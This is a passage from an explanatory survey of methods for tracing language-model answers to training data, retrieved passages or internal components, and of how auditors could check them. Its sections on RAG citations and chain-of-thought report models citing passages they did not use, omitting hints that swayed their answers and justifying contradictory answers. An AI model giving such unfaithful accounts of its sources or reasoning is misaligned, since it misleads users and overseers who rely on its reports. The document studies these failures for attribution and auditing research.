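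BM25 scores documents without using the language model. It scores each document by the words it shares with the query, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for the document's length. A page that states the capital of Poland will nearly always contain both "Warsaw" and "Poland", so BM25 is hard to outperform at finding such pages.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on ordinary pretraining text in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which introduced TrackStar. BM25 was again better at finding documents that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding documents that made the model more likely to give the answer. Worledge and colleagues named the first task corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. The two methods often found different documents.

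Documents that don't state a fact could influence the model's answer more than documents that do. A page that states the capital of Poland may add almost nothing if the model has already been trained on a thousand others. A news report that begins "Warsaw, 3 May" and never mentions Poland still makes "Warsaw" a more likely word, and a list of other countries' capitals teaches the model what kind of answer the question needs. An auditor who wants to know what caused the answer therefore shouldn't assume that a gradient method has made an error when it returns such documents, though it may have, because its scores are only estimates.

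In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found a similar gap. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, a document that supported the fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. For questions that required calculation, the most influential documents often demonstrated a method, such as a formula or a piece of code, without containing the answer. The same documents also tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type. So when a model works out an answer, it may have learned the method from its training documents even if none of them states the answer.

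### Tests with invented facts

Researchers can be surer which documents taught a model a fact if they invented the fact themselves. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They trained nine open models further on these articles, then asked questions whose short answers each came from one article. The task was to trace each model's answer back to its article.

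The researchers wrote several versions of each article to make word matching less useful. Paraphrases kept the facts but changed the wording. "Anti-documents" kept the topic, the name and much of the wording but deleted or altered the facts that answered the questions. The researchers also disguised the questions in four ways. The table gives the percentage of answers for which a method's top ten included a correct article, counting any version that kept the facts.

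| Form of the question | Best of eleven text-search methods | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| With content words replaced | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The ranking model is a small network trained on known pairs of answers and articles. It learns to score the true pair above mismatched ones, including pairs with an anti-document. Li and colleagues trained it on 80 per cent of the articles and tested it on the rest. An auditor would have trouble repeating this on an ordinary model, because nobody has a set of that model's answers with known sources.

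The comparison also leaves out BM25 and influence functions, the two methods at the centre of the earlier dispute. Only one of its eleven methods, MinHash, is based on shared wording. It estimates what proportion of their phrases two texts have in common, which is a poor way to match a short answer to a long article. On the two models with detailed results, it scored no more than 0.1 per cent, which is no better than picking ten articles at random.

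The paper also gives little reason to think that the model's internals help. Its second method, SteerFuse, compares the average hidden state a document produces with the output vectors for the words of the answer, and combines the result with text search. SteerFuse averaged 42.3 per cent, only 2.0 points above the better of its two parts. Internal evidence helped most when the researchers had replaced the question's content words. Li and colleagues say that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, but does not definitively show that the document caused it.

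Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested gradient methods against BM25, changing one property of the training text at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and stated each fact in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. For a fact with 50 documents, they counted how many a method placed in its top 50.

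A gradient method called TRAK found the source document about 90 per cent of the time when each fact had only one, but it found fewer than 10 per cent of the documents when each fact had 50. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70 to 45 per cent, and the other gradient methods did badly throughout. BM25, which searches by matching words, did well because the function's unusual name appears both in the question and in the documents about it.

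The researchers then added distractors, documents phrased like the test question but about a different function, and TRAK's score dropped to nearly zero. A method that ranks distractors highly isn't necessarily wrong, though, because they might have influenced the answer by teaching the model how to complete a sentence of that form. The drop with repetition is harder to explain this way, since all 50 documents state the fact.

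### Why gradient methods miss the important words

A document's influence score adds up contributions from all its tokens. In a document of 200 tokens, perhaps five express the fact, and the other 195 can drown them out. Yu and colleagues found that the usual loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token in the document, then

∇L = (1 − p) ∇L′

where L is the usual loss, −log p, and L′ is the negative of the log odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the model has learned the function so well that it predicts the returned value with a probability of 0.99. The factor 1 − p is then 0.01. For an unimportant word that the model predicts with a probability of 0.2, the factor is 0.8, so switching from log odds to the usual loss increases that word's weight 80-fold relative to the returned value's. The words that state the fact therefore count least when the model has learned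 the fact best. Log odds can help in the same way when the prompt and the memory hold the same fact.

Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss with log odds and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, plus distractors, the simplest gradient method found 1 per cent of the right documents without these changes. Either change alone raised this to about a third, and both together raised it to 100 per cent. Across six methods and all settings, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

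An invented function suits this remedy unusually well, because the whole fact sits in a couple of tokens. The team therefore also used FTRACE-TREX, Akyürek and colleagues' set of real facts. To test for causation, they removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. With log odds, removing TRAK's choices lowered accuracy by 40 per cent, compared with 8 per cent before. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC rose from 30 to 46 per cent. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference on these documents, so most of the improvement came from the log odds. These results are better evidence than the recall scores that using log odds helps to find documents the model depended on, although they still concern facts taught by fine-tuning.

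### A test with real facts

Sindlinger and colleagues studied facts learned in ordinary pretraining. They trained a small model from scratch on about 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on multiple-choice facts. They counted a fact as learned only if the model got it right in three different wordings. For each learned fact, they removed every sentence that mentioned both of its names, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one of the names was fairly uncommon, they also removed sentences that mentioned it alone. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

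Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the text, the first model answered 20.5 per cent correctly, or about 660. The second model lost only 261 of these, so the removed sentences evidently weren't the only way to get the answer. The filter worked on single sentences, so it could miss a fact stated across two of them, and a model can sometimes predict a birthplace or a nationality from a name.

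Judging by the overall scores, the second model also got about 160 facts right that the first had got wrong. Some of these gains came from removing competing wrong answers. If the training text no longer mentions Warsaw, for example, the model is less likely to choose it over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Other gains may be due to chance, since the researchers trained each model only once, with the text in a different order. Chance could equally explain why the second model lost some of the 261 facts. The first model may not have learned those answers from the removed sentences, which makes the sentences a less reliable standard for judging influence functions.

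For each of those 261 facts, the researchers checked which sentences the influence functions ranked highest. At best, 26 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. On a second collection of texts, with 52 such facts, the best figure was 35 per cent.

They also sorted by type the Wikipedia sentences ranked highest by K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC. Two-thirds contained only one of the two names. About a fifth were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think these score highly because their version of the method scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. If so, the fragments' high scores come from the scoring method rather than real influence.

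The other single-name sentences are harder to judge. A model may well learn to answer "Buenos Aires" partly from how often it sees the name, in which case a gradient method would be right to list these sentences. To find out, the researchers would have to remove only these sentences and retrain the model.

BM25 did worse than the gradient methods in this test, contrary to the earlier results, but the scoring put it at a disadvantage. The main scoring method subtracted a document's score for a false statement from its score for the true one. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel out for BM25, and any sentence that mentions France scores well. When the researchers scored the true statement alone, BM25 improved substantially.

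| Test | Training | What counts as a correct document | Gradient methods | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Further training on invented articles | Any version of the article that keeps the facts | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yu and colleagues | Fine-tuning on invented facts | Any document that states the fact | Mostly poor, much better with log odds and top tokens | Strong |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Wikipedia, from scratch | A sentence with both names | At most 26% of the top ten correct | Weak on the main score, much better on the true statement alone |

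The results differ largely because the tests use different tasks. When a fact is invented, the model could only have learned it from the documents that state it, so the documents that state the fact and the documents that influenced the answer are nearly the same, and a method that finds one set finds the other. In ordinary text the two sets differ, so a method's score depends on which set the test counts as correct. Invented names also help BM25 because they are rare words, which it weights heavily.

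A planted false claim about a medicine resembles the invented facts because it is specific and appears on only a few pages. An auditor with the training text has a fair chance of finding those pages, probably by starting with a word search. Tracing the capital of Poland is more like the Wikipedia test. Thousands of documents may each have contributed a little, and if so, no method could produce a short, accurate list of sources.

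### What exact matching can and can't show

A simpler approach is to search the training text for the model's own words. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds stretches of it that appear word for word in the training text. It can search trillions of tokens in seconds because it uses an index and calculates no gradients. It needs access to the training text, which few developers publish.

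Searching the training text for a model's exact words shows with certainty whether they appear there. But "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" might match thousands of pages, and the search doesn't show which of them influenced the model, or whether it would have written the same sentence without training on any of them. The search would also miss a page that says "Poland's government sits in its capital, Warsaw", though the model could easily have learned the fact there. If the model inferred its answer, the search may find no match, or only an accidental one with a common phrase.

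Long matches are much better evidence. If a model reproduces a run of 60 unusual words that occurs in only one training document, it probably memorised them from that document. An auditor could use exact matching to look for remembered test solutions like those OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. For a fact that the model states in its own words, a match shows only that a supporting page was available in training.

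### Tracing a component or a concept

An influence function doesn't have to start from an answer. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, start from one part of the model, such as an induction head, the kind of attention head that continues a repeated sequence. They replace the loss on the answer with a measure f of how well the head does its job:

I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Both gradients and H now cover only the head's own weights. The minus sign is there because a helpful document should raise f but lower a loss.

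Chen and colleagues applied this to four small Pythia models, scoring the training text from the period in which induction heads form. They then repeated that period of training, either leaving out the highest-scoring samples (at most 10 per cent of the total) or adding extra copies of them. Removing the samples delayed or weakened the heads, and adding copies made them form sooner. Removing or copying random samples had almost no effect.

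The influential samples were full of repetition. They included XML and LaTeX code, database rows and meaningless strings of repeated letters. That makes sense for a head that continues repeated sequences. These samples affected how quickly the heads formed, but the heads eventually reached a similar strength in every version. They kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the samples during the period, so no small set of documents was indispensable.

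Even when an answer's content comes entirely from the prompt, the model learned to copy during training, possibly from pages of XML unrelated to the subject. A researcher tracing a fact in this way would have to start from a component that stores facts, such as the head in GPT-2 that produces capital cities. Chen and colleagues ran their retraining tests only on induction heads and the heads that supply them with information about the previous token. Their method also leaves out a document's indirect effects through other parts of the model. Those effects could matter a lot for facts, because recall involves many feed-forward layers as well as attention heads.

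Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, looked for the fine-tuning examples that had made a model malicious. In one case, the model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. An ordinary influence function, which starts from the words of the answer, pointed to training text about legal terms and tax relief. Their method starts instead from the model's activity along a direction in its hidden states that represents a concept. Using an "evil" direction, they found training text about crime and conspiracy theories.

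The researchers tested Concept Influence on four sets of fine-tuning data. Half the examples in each set were bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, trained again, and had another language model rate the result for malice. Removing the examples picked by Concept Influence reduced malice more than removing those picked by ordinary influence functions.

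A much faster version skips the gradients and measures how strongly each example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for an ordinary influence function. It often worked about as well, and it worked best on a real collection of conversations. But it sometimes failed completely when the training data didn't resemble the behaviour. For instance, training on mistakes in mathematics could make a model more malicious, even though the mistakes didn't look malicious. The faster version finds examples that express a concept, much as BM25 finds documents that state a fact, and neither calculates how training on them changed the model.

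Kowal and colleagues' approach could be useful for tracing answers that a model infers, though they didn't try to trace facts. A researcher could start from the Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and look for the documents that taught the model to connect Dallas with Texas, even if none of them mentions Austin. The researcher would still have to check the result by retraining the model or by some intervention that takes less compute.

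### Regions of the training text

If scores for single documents are unreliable, adding them up across groups of documents may help. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, did this for OLMo3-7B, a model whose training text is public. They sorted a sample of the text into 576 groups, by 24 topics and 24 formats, and used TrackStar to estimate how much each group supported the model's performance on tests of social and scientific reasoning. The two kinds of reasoning depended on clearly different parts of the training text. The contrast was weaker for tests of knowledge.

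To check that the groups mattered, Matlin and colleagues used *unlearning*, further training that makes a model worse at chosen material. Literature had scored highly for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, and making the model unlearn literature lowered its score on that test more than the random baselines did. They call this partial causal validation, which seems fair. Unlearning takes far less compute than retraining, but it can damage related abilities, and the resulting model isn't the same as one trained without literature.

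The same check worked on two other models trained on public text, but the map of influential groups differed from one collection to another. An auditor therefore can't assume that an open model's map holds for a commercial one.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation, and groups of documents are probably a better unit for that than single documents. Attribution to groups could help a developer decide which kinds of text to filter out, or understand why a model is good at something it shouldn't be. It would be little use for finding one planted page about a medicine, because that page's influence would be too small to notice in the total for thousands of honest ones.

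## Can a model report its own sources?

Most users lack the access and computing power to trace an answer through hidden states or training documents. It would be far simpler if the model reported its source. Chatbots with a search tool already put citations after sentences, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a few experimental models name the training data behind an answer. But the model also generates these reports, and they can be wrong even when the answer is right.

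### Citations that follow the answer

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the search tool returns a page that names Berlin. The model can write "Berlin" from memory, then find a passage that contains the word and cite it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *post-rationalisation*. The citation is correct and looks the same as one from a model that took the answer from the page. The paper calls a citation *faithful* only if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and causally affected it.

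Some systems can't produce faithful citations because they write the answer first and then run a separate search for documents that support it. Wallat and colleagues tested a more promising kind, in which the model sees the documents first and writes the citations itself. Their model was Command R+, which has 104 billion weights and which the company Cohere trained specifically for RAG. The test had three steps:

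1. The model answers a real Google query from five Wikipedia passages, with citations.
2. The researchers take a short phrase that the model gave a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different passage.
3. They run the model again and check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

The model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when it was a random passage, 57 per cent when it was a relevant passage the model hadn't cited before, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages seem to exclude the 30 to 37 per cent of runs in which the model didn't repeat the phrase. If those runs were included, the 57 per cent would fall to roughly 36 to 40 per cent.

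The experiment measured how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, so it doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. It also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in the original passage and then chosen which passage to cite by matching words.

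Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still in the context.

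They also ran the model on the same passages without the planted words, as a control. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited all of these somewhere in its answer without the planting and 79 to 90 per cent of them after it, so the high figure is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence that the planted words came from, the figure was 11 to 20 per cent.

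Planting the words in relevant passages that the model hadn't cited moved the citation in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as one unfaithful citation in seven, which again treats the effect of planting as a rate for ordinary citations. They also acknowledge that citing the passage might count as following instructions, since the model was told to answer only from the passages and the passage does then contain the words. They haven't checked by hand how often this applies.

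Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had made from the same Qwen model by *reinforcement learning*, which in this case rewarded correct final answers. None of the agents cited more carefully than the original model, and on the web pages one of them followed the planted words in 5.9 per cent of cases, about twice the original model's rate. However, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points, so an agent could have cut a rate of 14 per cent by a third without the researchers noticing. They also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them run their own searches. Still, a reward that ignores citations does not encourage a model to cite the passage it used.

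These experiments show that a citation can depend on a passage's wording even when the answer stays the same. Command R+ and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, so the results don't show how often the leading assistants of 2026 misattribute their answers.

### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to look for the computation behind a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a one-sentence document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked for the capital of Uganda. The instructions were to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. In a second run, the document was an irrelevant sentence of the same form.

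After the answer, the model either opens a square bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured the gap between the logits of these two tokens, and scored each patch by

score = (patched gap − irrelevant gap) / (relevant gap − irrelevant gap)

Suppose the gap is 4 with the relevant document and −6 with the irrelevant one, a difference of 10. A patch that raises the gap from −6 to −1 scores 5/10, which means it restored half of the tendency to cite.

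The most revealing result came from patching the hidden state at the word "Uganda" in the question, which could restore or remove the citation even though the question is the same in both runs. That hidden state evidently records that the name also appeared in the document. Many attention heads and feed-forward layers then affect whether the model cites. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60 per cent of the tendency to cite, but no single head could restore more than about 30 per cent.

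Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names, and that the decision to cite may run in parallel with producing the answer and not depend on it. The experiment does not fully support the first conclusion, because the relevant document always named the subject of the question and the irrelevant one named something else. When asked for the capital of Uganda, a model that read the document properly would also have to start by finding "Uganda" in it. The two explanations could be tested with a document stating that Uganda exports coffee. If the model cited this document for the answer "Kampala", it would be matching names.

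The evidence that the model produces the answer and the citation through separate processes is also indirect. The hidden state at the answer wasn't among the strongest influences on the citation, but the researchers didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they couldn't compare the two processes. A more direct test would swap the source of the answer while leaving the names unchanged and check whether the citation disappeared.

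For now, the deletion test and BLIP (the tool by Lin and colleagues), both described earlier, are better ways to check a citation than asking the model.

### Does written reasoning mention its sources?

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before the final answer. If the steps include "the document gives 1984", a reader will assume the year came from the document. Researchers have tested such accounts by planting a hint in the prompt as a source whose effect they can measure.

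Researchers first ask the model a multiple-choice question without a hint and record its answer. Then they ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention the hint. The score is the share of switched answers where the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

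The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete.

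Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was only 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9 per cent for hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

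These rates are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in what they show the user. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and normally leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

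A model may also be less likely to mention a helpful hint than a harmful one. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, a model's reasoning may be a poor guide to its sources, since retrieved documents are usually provided to help.

The problem also occurs with ordinary questions that contain no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models giving contradictory answers to paired questions and justifying both. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be a good account of why the model answered "yes". Models trained to reason at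 length were more faithful, but not entirely.

Omissions matter most for provenance. Suppose a hint decides 40 of 100 answers, and the model mentions it in a quarter of those 40 and in none of the other 60. Then 30 of the 90 answers that don't mention the hint still depended on it. So if a source doesn't appear in the reasoning, that is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. A mention is better evidence, but these experiments measured how often models leave out real influences, not how often they name false ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds, described earlier, shows that a model can also describe a method it didn't use.

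Written reasoning steps have an advantage over other self-reports because the model can read them as it continues. If it writes "Dallas is in Texas" and then "so the capital is Austin", the first sentence may have supplied the premise for the second. An auditor can test this by changing "Texas" to "California" in the text, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the answer changes. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues shortened or corrupted Claude models' reasoning in this way and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

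### Training a model to name its data

A model can't report which training documents it learned from if nothing in its training identified them. *Source-aware training*, which Khalifa and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each document an identifier and teaches the model to cite it. *DebugLM* instead gives one label to a whole dataset, because developers usually inspect or remove data in collections. It works like this:

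1. The developer assigns a tag, a new token, to each dataset.
2. The model trains on two versions of every example. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other has a special debug token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer.
3. When the developer later puts the debug token before a question, the model answers and adds a tag. Without the token, it just answers.

Training minimises the sum of two losses,

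L = L_standard + β L_debug

where β sets how much weight the tagged version gets. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on five datasets, including medical questions, questions about invented authors, harmful requests, and WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. On new questions from the same datasets, the models gave the right tag about 96 per cent of the time. They could also learn to refuse questions associated with a tag that the developer chose, which would let a developer block the effects of a bad dataset without retraining.

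The tag could still be a guess from the subject matter. The researchers trained a separate model with about 1 billion weights to identify the dataset from the answer's text alone, and it scored 98 to 99 per cent. It had no access to the larger model's internals, so a high score is possible without any record of where the answer came from. *DebugLM* counters that its tags remained accurate when the models answered multiple-choice questions with only a letter, while the accuracy of text-matching methods collapsed. But the text-matching methods were given only the letter, whereas the tagging models also had the question, and a medical question is easy to recognise whatever the answer looks like.

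Two of the paper's results suggest that the tagged source often isn't the cause of the answer. Qwen3-8B answered 77.1 per cent of the WMDP questions correctly before this training and 78.2 per cent afterwards, when it tagged every answer as coming from WMDP. Most of the knowledge behind the correct answers must have come from the model's original training, which had no tag.

The other result comes from questions that needed facts from two tagged sources. The researchers sampled ten responses to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once, with no penalty for wrong ones. The models succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, but answered only 30 per cent (Llama) and 21 per cent (Qwen) of the questions correctly. In most cases, then, the models tagged the sources needed for the answer but got the answer wrong.

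A researcher could test whether a tag depends on the source or the subject by putting some medical facts in the dataset about invented authors. A model that tracks its sources should tag those facts as coming from the authors dataset, while a model that guesses from the subject would tag them as medical. The researcher could also retrain the model without one dataset and check whether the answers tagged with that dataset disappear.

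Adding the tags lowered both models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama's score fell from 58.6 to 52.1 per cent, and Qwen's fell from 70.1 to 68.7. These drops are measured against the models before any of the new training, so the tags may not be responsible for the whole loss. Llama took 1.46 seconds to produce a response with its tag, slightly less than generating an ordinary response and running the separate classifier.

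### Building the sources into the last layer

*PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025) describes language models that the authors' company, Guide Labs, designed to link every predicted token to training text. The links come from the final layer, not from a report written by the model. This layer divides each prediction among *prototypes*, vectors that each represent a cluster of similar training passages. The largest model has 16,384 prototypes.

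The calculation starts from z, the hidden state that an ordinary model would convert directly into logits. PRISM measures how similar z is to each prototype, keeps a small number of the closest, and adds them up in proportion to their similarity. Whatever part of z this sum doesn't reproduce is the *residual*, r. The logits are then

ℓ = Wr + Σᵢ αᵢ(Wpᵢ)

where pᵢ is a prototype, αᵢ is its similarity to z, and W converts a vector into logits. Suppose "Warsaw" has a logit of 10, with 4, 2 and 1 coming from three prototypes and 3 from the residual. The prototypes then account for 70 per cent of it. To connect a prototype to training text, the developers pass the text through the model and save the passages that activate the prototype most strongly.

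This division is exact, but that alone proves little, because the residual is defined as whatever is left over and the sum would come out right even with random prototypes. PRISM's prototypes are more meaningful than random ones because training keeps the residual small and pulls each prototype towards hidden states that real text produces. Ley and Adebayo also show that strengthening the prototypes for science and technology makes the model write more about those subjects.

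But the link from a prototype to its passages is based on similarity, so a passage can activate the prototype strongly without having taught the model anything that the other passages didn't. Ley and Adebayo call the attribution faithful, but they don't report testing it by removing the passages and retraining the model. The prototypes also break down only the last step of the computation. If a model copies "firefighter" from a biography in the prompt, the hidden state z already contains the result, so PRISM would list training passages that resemble the situation without showing that the word came from the prompt.

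The company reports that adding the prototypes made its largest model, with about 1.6 billion weights, 1.7 per cent bigger and lengthened training by less than 2 per cent. The model's loss on new text was 2.84, compared with 2.72 for an ordinary model of that size. The increase is within the 5 per cent the company advertises, but an ordinary model with half as many weights did better, with a loss of 2.78. The average score on other tests fell less, from 45.8 to 44.7 per cent, and was slightly above the smaller model's 44.4.

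The prototype contributions in PRISM's report add up to the logits, so the report, unlike a *DebugLM* tag, isn't a second prediction. Only the link between those contributions and particular training documents remains unproven.

### Requiring evidence for every claim

A developer could also require outside evidence instead of relying on models to report their sources. *The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models*, the 2026 position paper mentioned earlier, proposes allowing no factual claim without evidence that entails it. The paper argues that models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, so what they remember can't reliably show where a fact came from. It also proposes separating the component that writes claims from the one that authorises them, and measuring how many factual claims get through without evidence.

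The rule works for claims that a single page can settle, such as Air Canada's refund policy, but it is harder to apply to inferred answers. Perhaps no page states that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, but one page states that Dallas is in Texas and another that Austin is the capital of Texas. If the two pages together count as support, the authorising component has to make the inference itself. If that component is a language model, it could supply a missing premise from its own memory, and the system would again depend on knowledge that nobody can trace.

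Many useful inferences are also not entailed by the evidence. Haiku suggested checking a pregnant woman for visual disturbances because her symptoms made pre-eclampsia likely but not certain. A rule requiring entailment would block any claim that she has the condition, which seems right, but it could also block the advice to check unless a medical guideline covered her case.

Common knowledge causes a different problem, because some of it is so obvious that hardly anyone writes it down. A page stating that Paris is the capital of France is easy to cite, whether or not the model learned the fact there, but few pages state that a person born in 1990 couldn't have voted in 1980. A system that searched for such a page might find none and decline to make the claim.

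If model-written text makes a model's memory unreliable, it can also make the evidence unreliable, because the same text can fill the web pages that the authorising component consults. The rule therefore needs a way to judge evidence as well as find it.

A more workable version would let the system present a claim as an inference and list its premises, with evidence for each one that isn't common knowledge. Unlike the model's own account of its sources, this would let a reader check the premises and judge whether the conclusion follows, even if the model reached it another way, perhaps by remembering it whole.

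## What could an auditor establish about a deployed system?

In the experiments described so far, researchers could inspect the model's internals, rewrite its prompts and sometimes retrain it. An auditor of a deployed system usually has much less access. If a hospital runs a medical assistant, the hospital may hold the documents and logs while another company holds the model's weights and training text, so the auditor depends on both to share them.

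With the least access, an auditor can only send questions and read the answers. Logs also show the exact text the model received, including retrieved passages. With access to the weights, the auditor can also examine the model's *activations*, its internal values, such as hidden states and the outputs of attention heads. The fullest access includes the training text. The table shows how far each level helps with the four questions about source, assuming each level includes the ones above it.

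| Access | Context or memory? | Which passage? | Which training documents? | Stored or derived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Only for text the auditor supplies | Only for text the auditor supplies | No | Can show that the model is able to derive an answer |
| Logs, with reruns | Yes, if deleting the text changes the answer | Usually, unless passages repeat each other | No | Yes, if the premises are in the context |
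| Weights and activations | Some evidence even when both sources agree | More precise evidence | No | Sometimes, by swapping an intermediate fact |
| Training data | Can show whether the fact was there to learn | Nothing further | A list of candidates | Can show whether any document states the answer |

From outputs alone, an auditor can learn a lot about what a model can do, but little about how it produced a particular answer. When the system runs its own search, the auditor can't see which passages came back, so they can't delete passages to test whether the answer changes. Asking the model which passages it used is a poor substitute. Lin and colleagues asked three models for the line numbers of the sentences behind their answers, then tested whether those sentences were enough to reproduce the answers. The sentences were enough in 74 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 65 per cent for GPT-4o-mini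 and 53 per cent for Gemini 2 Flash, though newer models may do better.

Logs make the deletion test possible if the auditor can rerun the same version of the model on an edited copy of the logged text. Many services choose each token partly at random, so the auditor also needs several runs. If a wrong figure appears in 18 of 20 runs with a passage and 2 of 20 without it, the passage clearly matters, but a result of 11 against 9 could easily be chance.

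An auditor can use a probe even if the service didn't save the model's activations. The activations depend only on the weights and the tokens, so the developer can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences, by running the logged prompt and answer through the same model. The log must contain the exact text the model processed, including any hidden instructions from the operator, and show where the system cut off a long document.

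A developer that wants to keep its weights private could run the probe itself and send the auditor only the scores. The auditor could include test prompts for which the source of the answer is already known, such as questions about an invented drug. This would expose a broken probe, but not one that relies on the shortcuts described earlier, because a shortcut also gives the right label in easy cases.

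### Training data without the model

An auditor might get the training text but not the model's weights. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested whether a stand-in model could help. They trained the stand-in on the same data as the target model, then used the gradient method TRAK to estimate how much each training example influenced the stand-in's outputs.

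To check these estimates, they trained the real target model 50 times on random subsets of the data. For each test item they calculated

score = rank correlation between f_j and Σ_{i in S_j} τᵢ

Here f_j is the target's output after training on subset S_j, and τᵢ is the stand-in's estimate of example i's influence. A score of 1 means the estimates put the 50 subsets in the right order, and a score near 0 means they order them about as well as chance.

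| Target model | Stand-in | Size relative to target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Same design | 1.00 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-9 (classifies images) | Same design | 1.00 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 |

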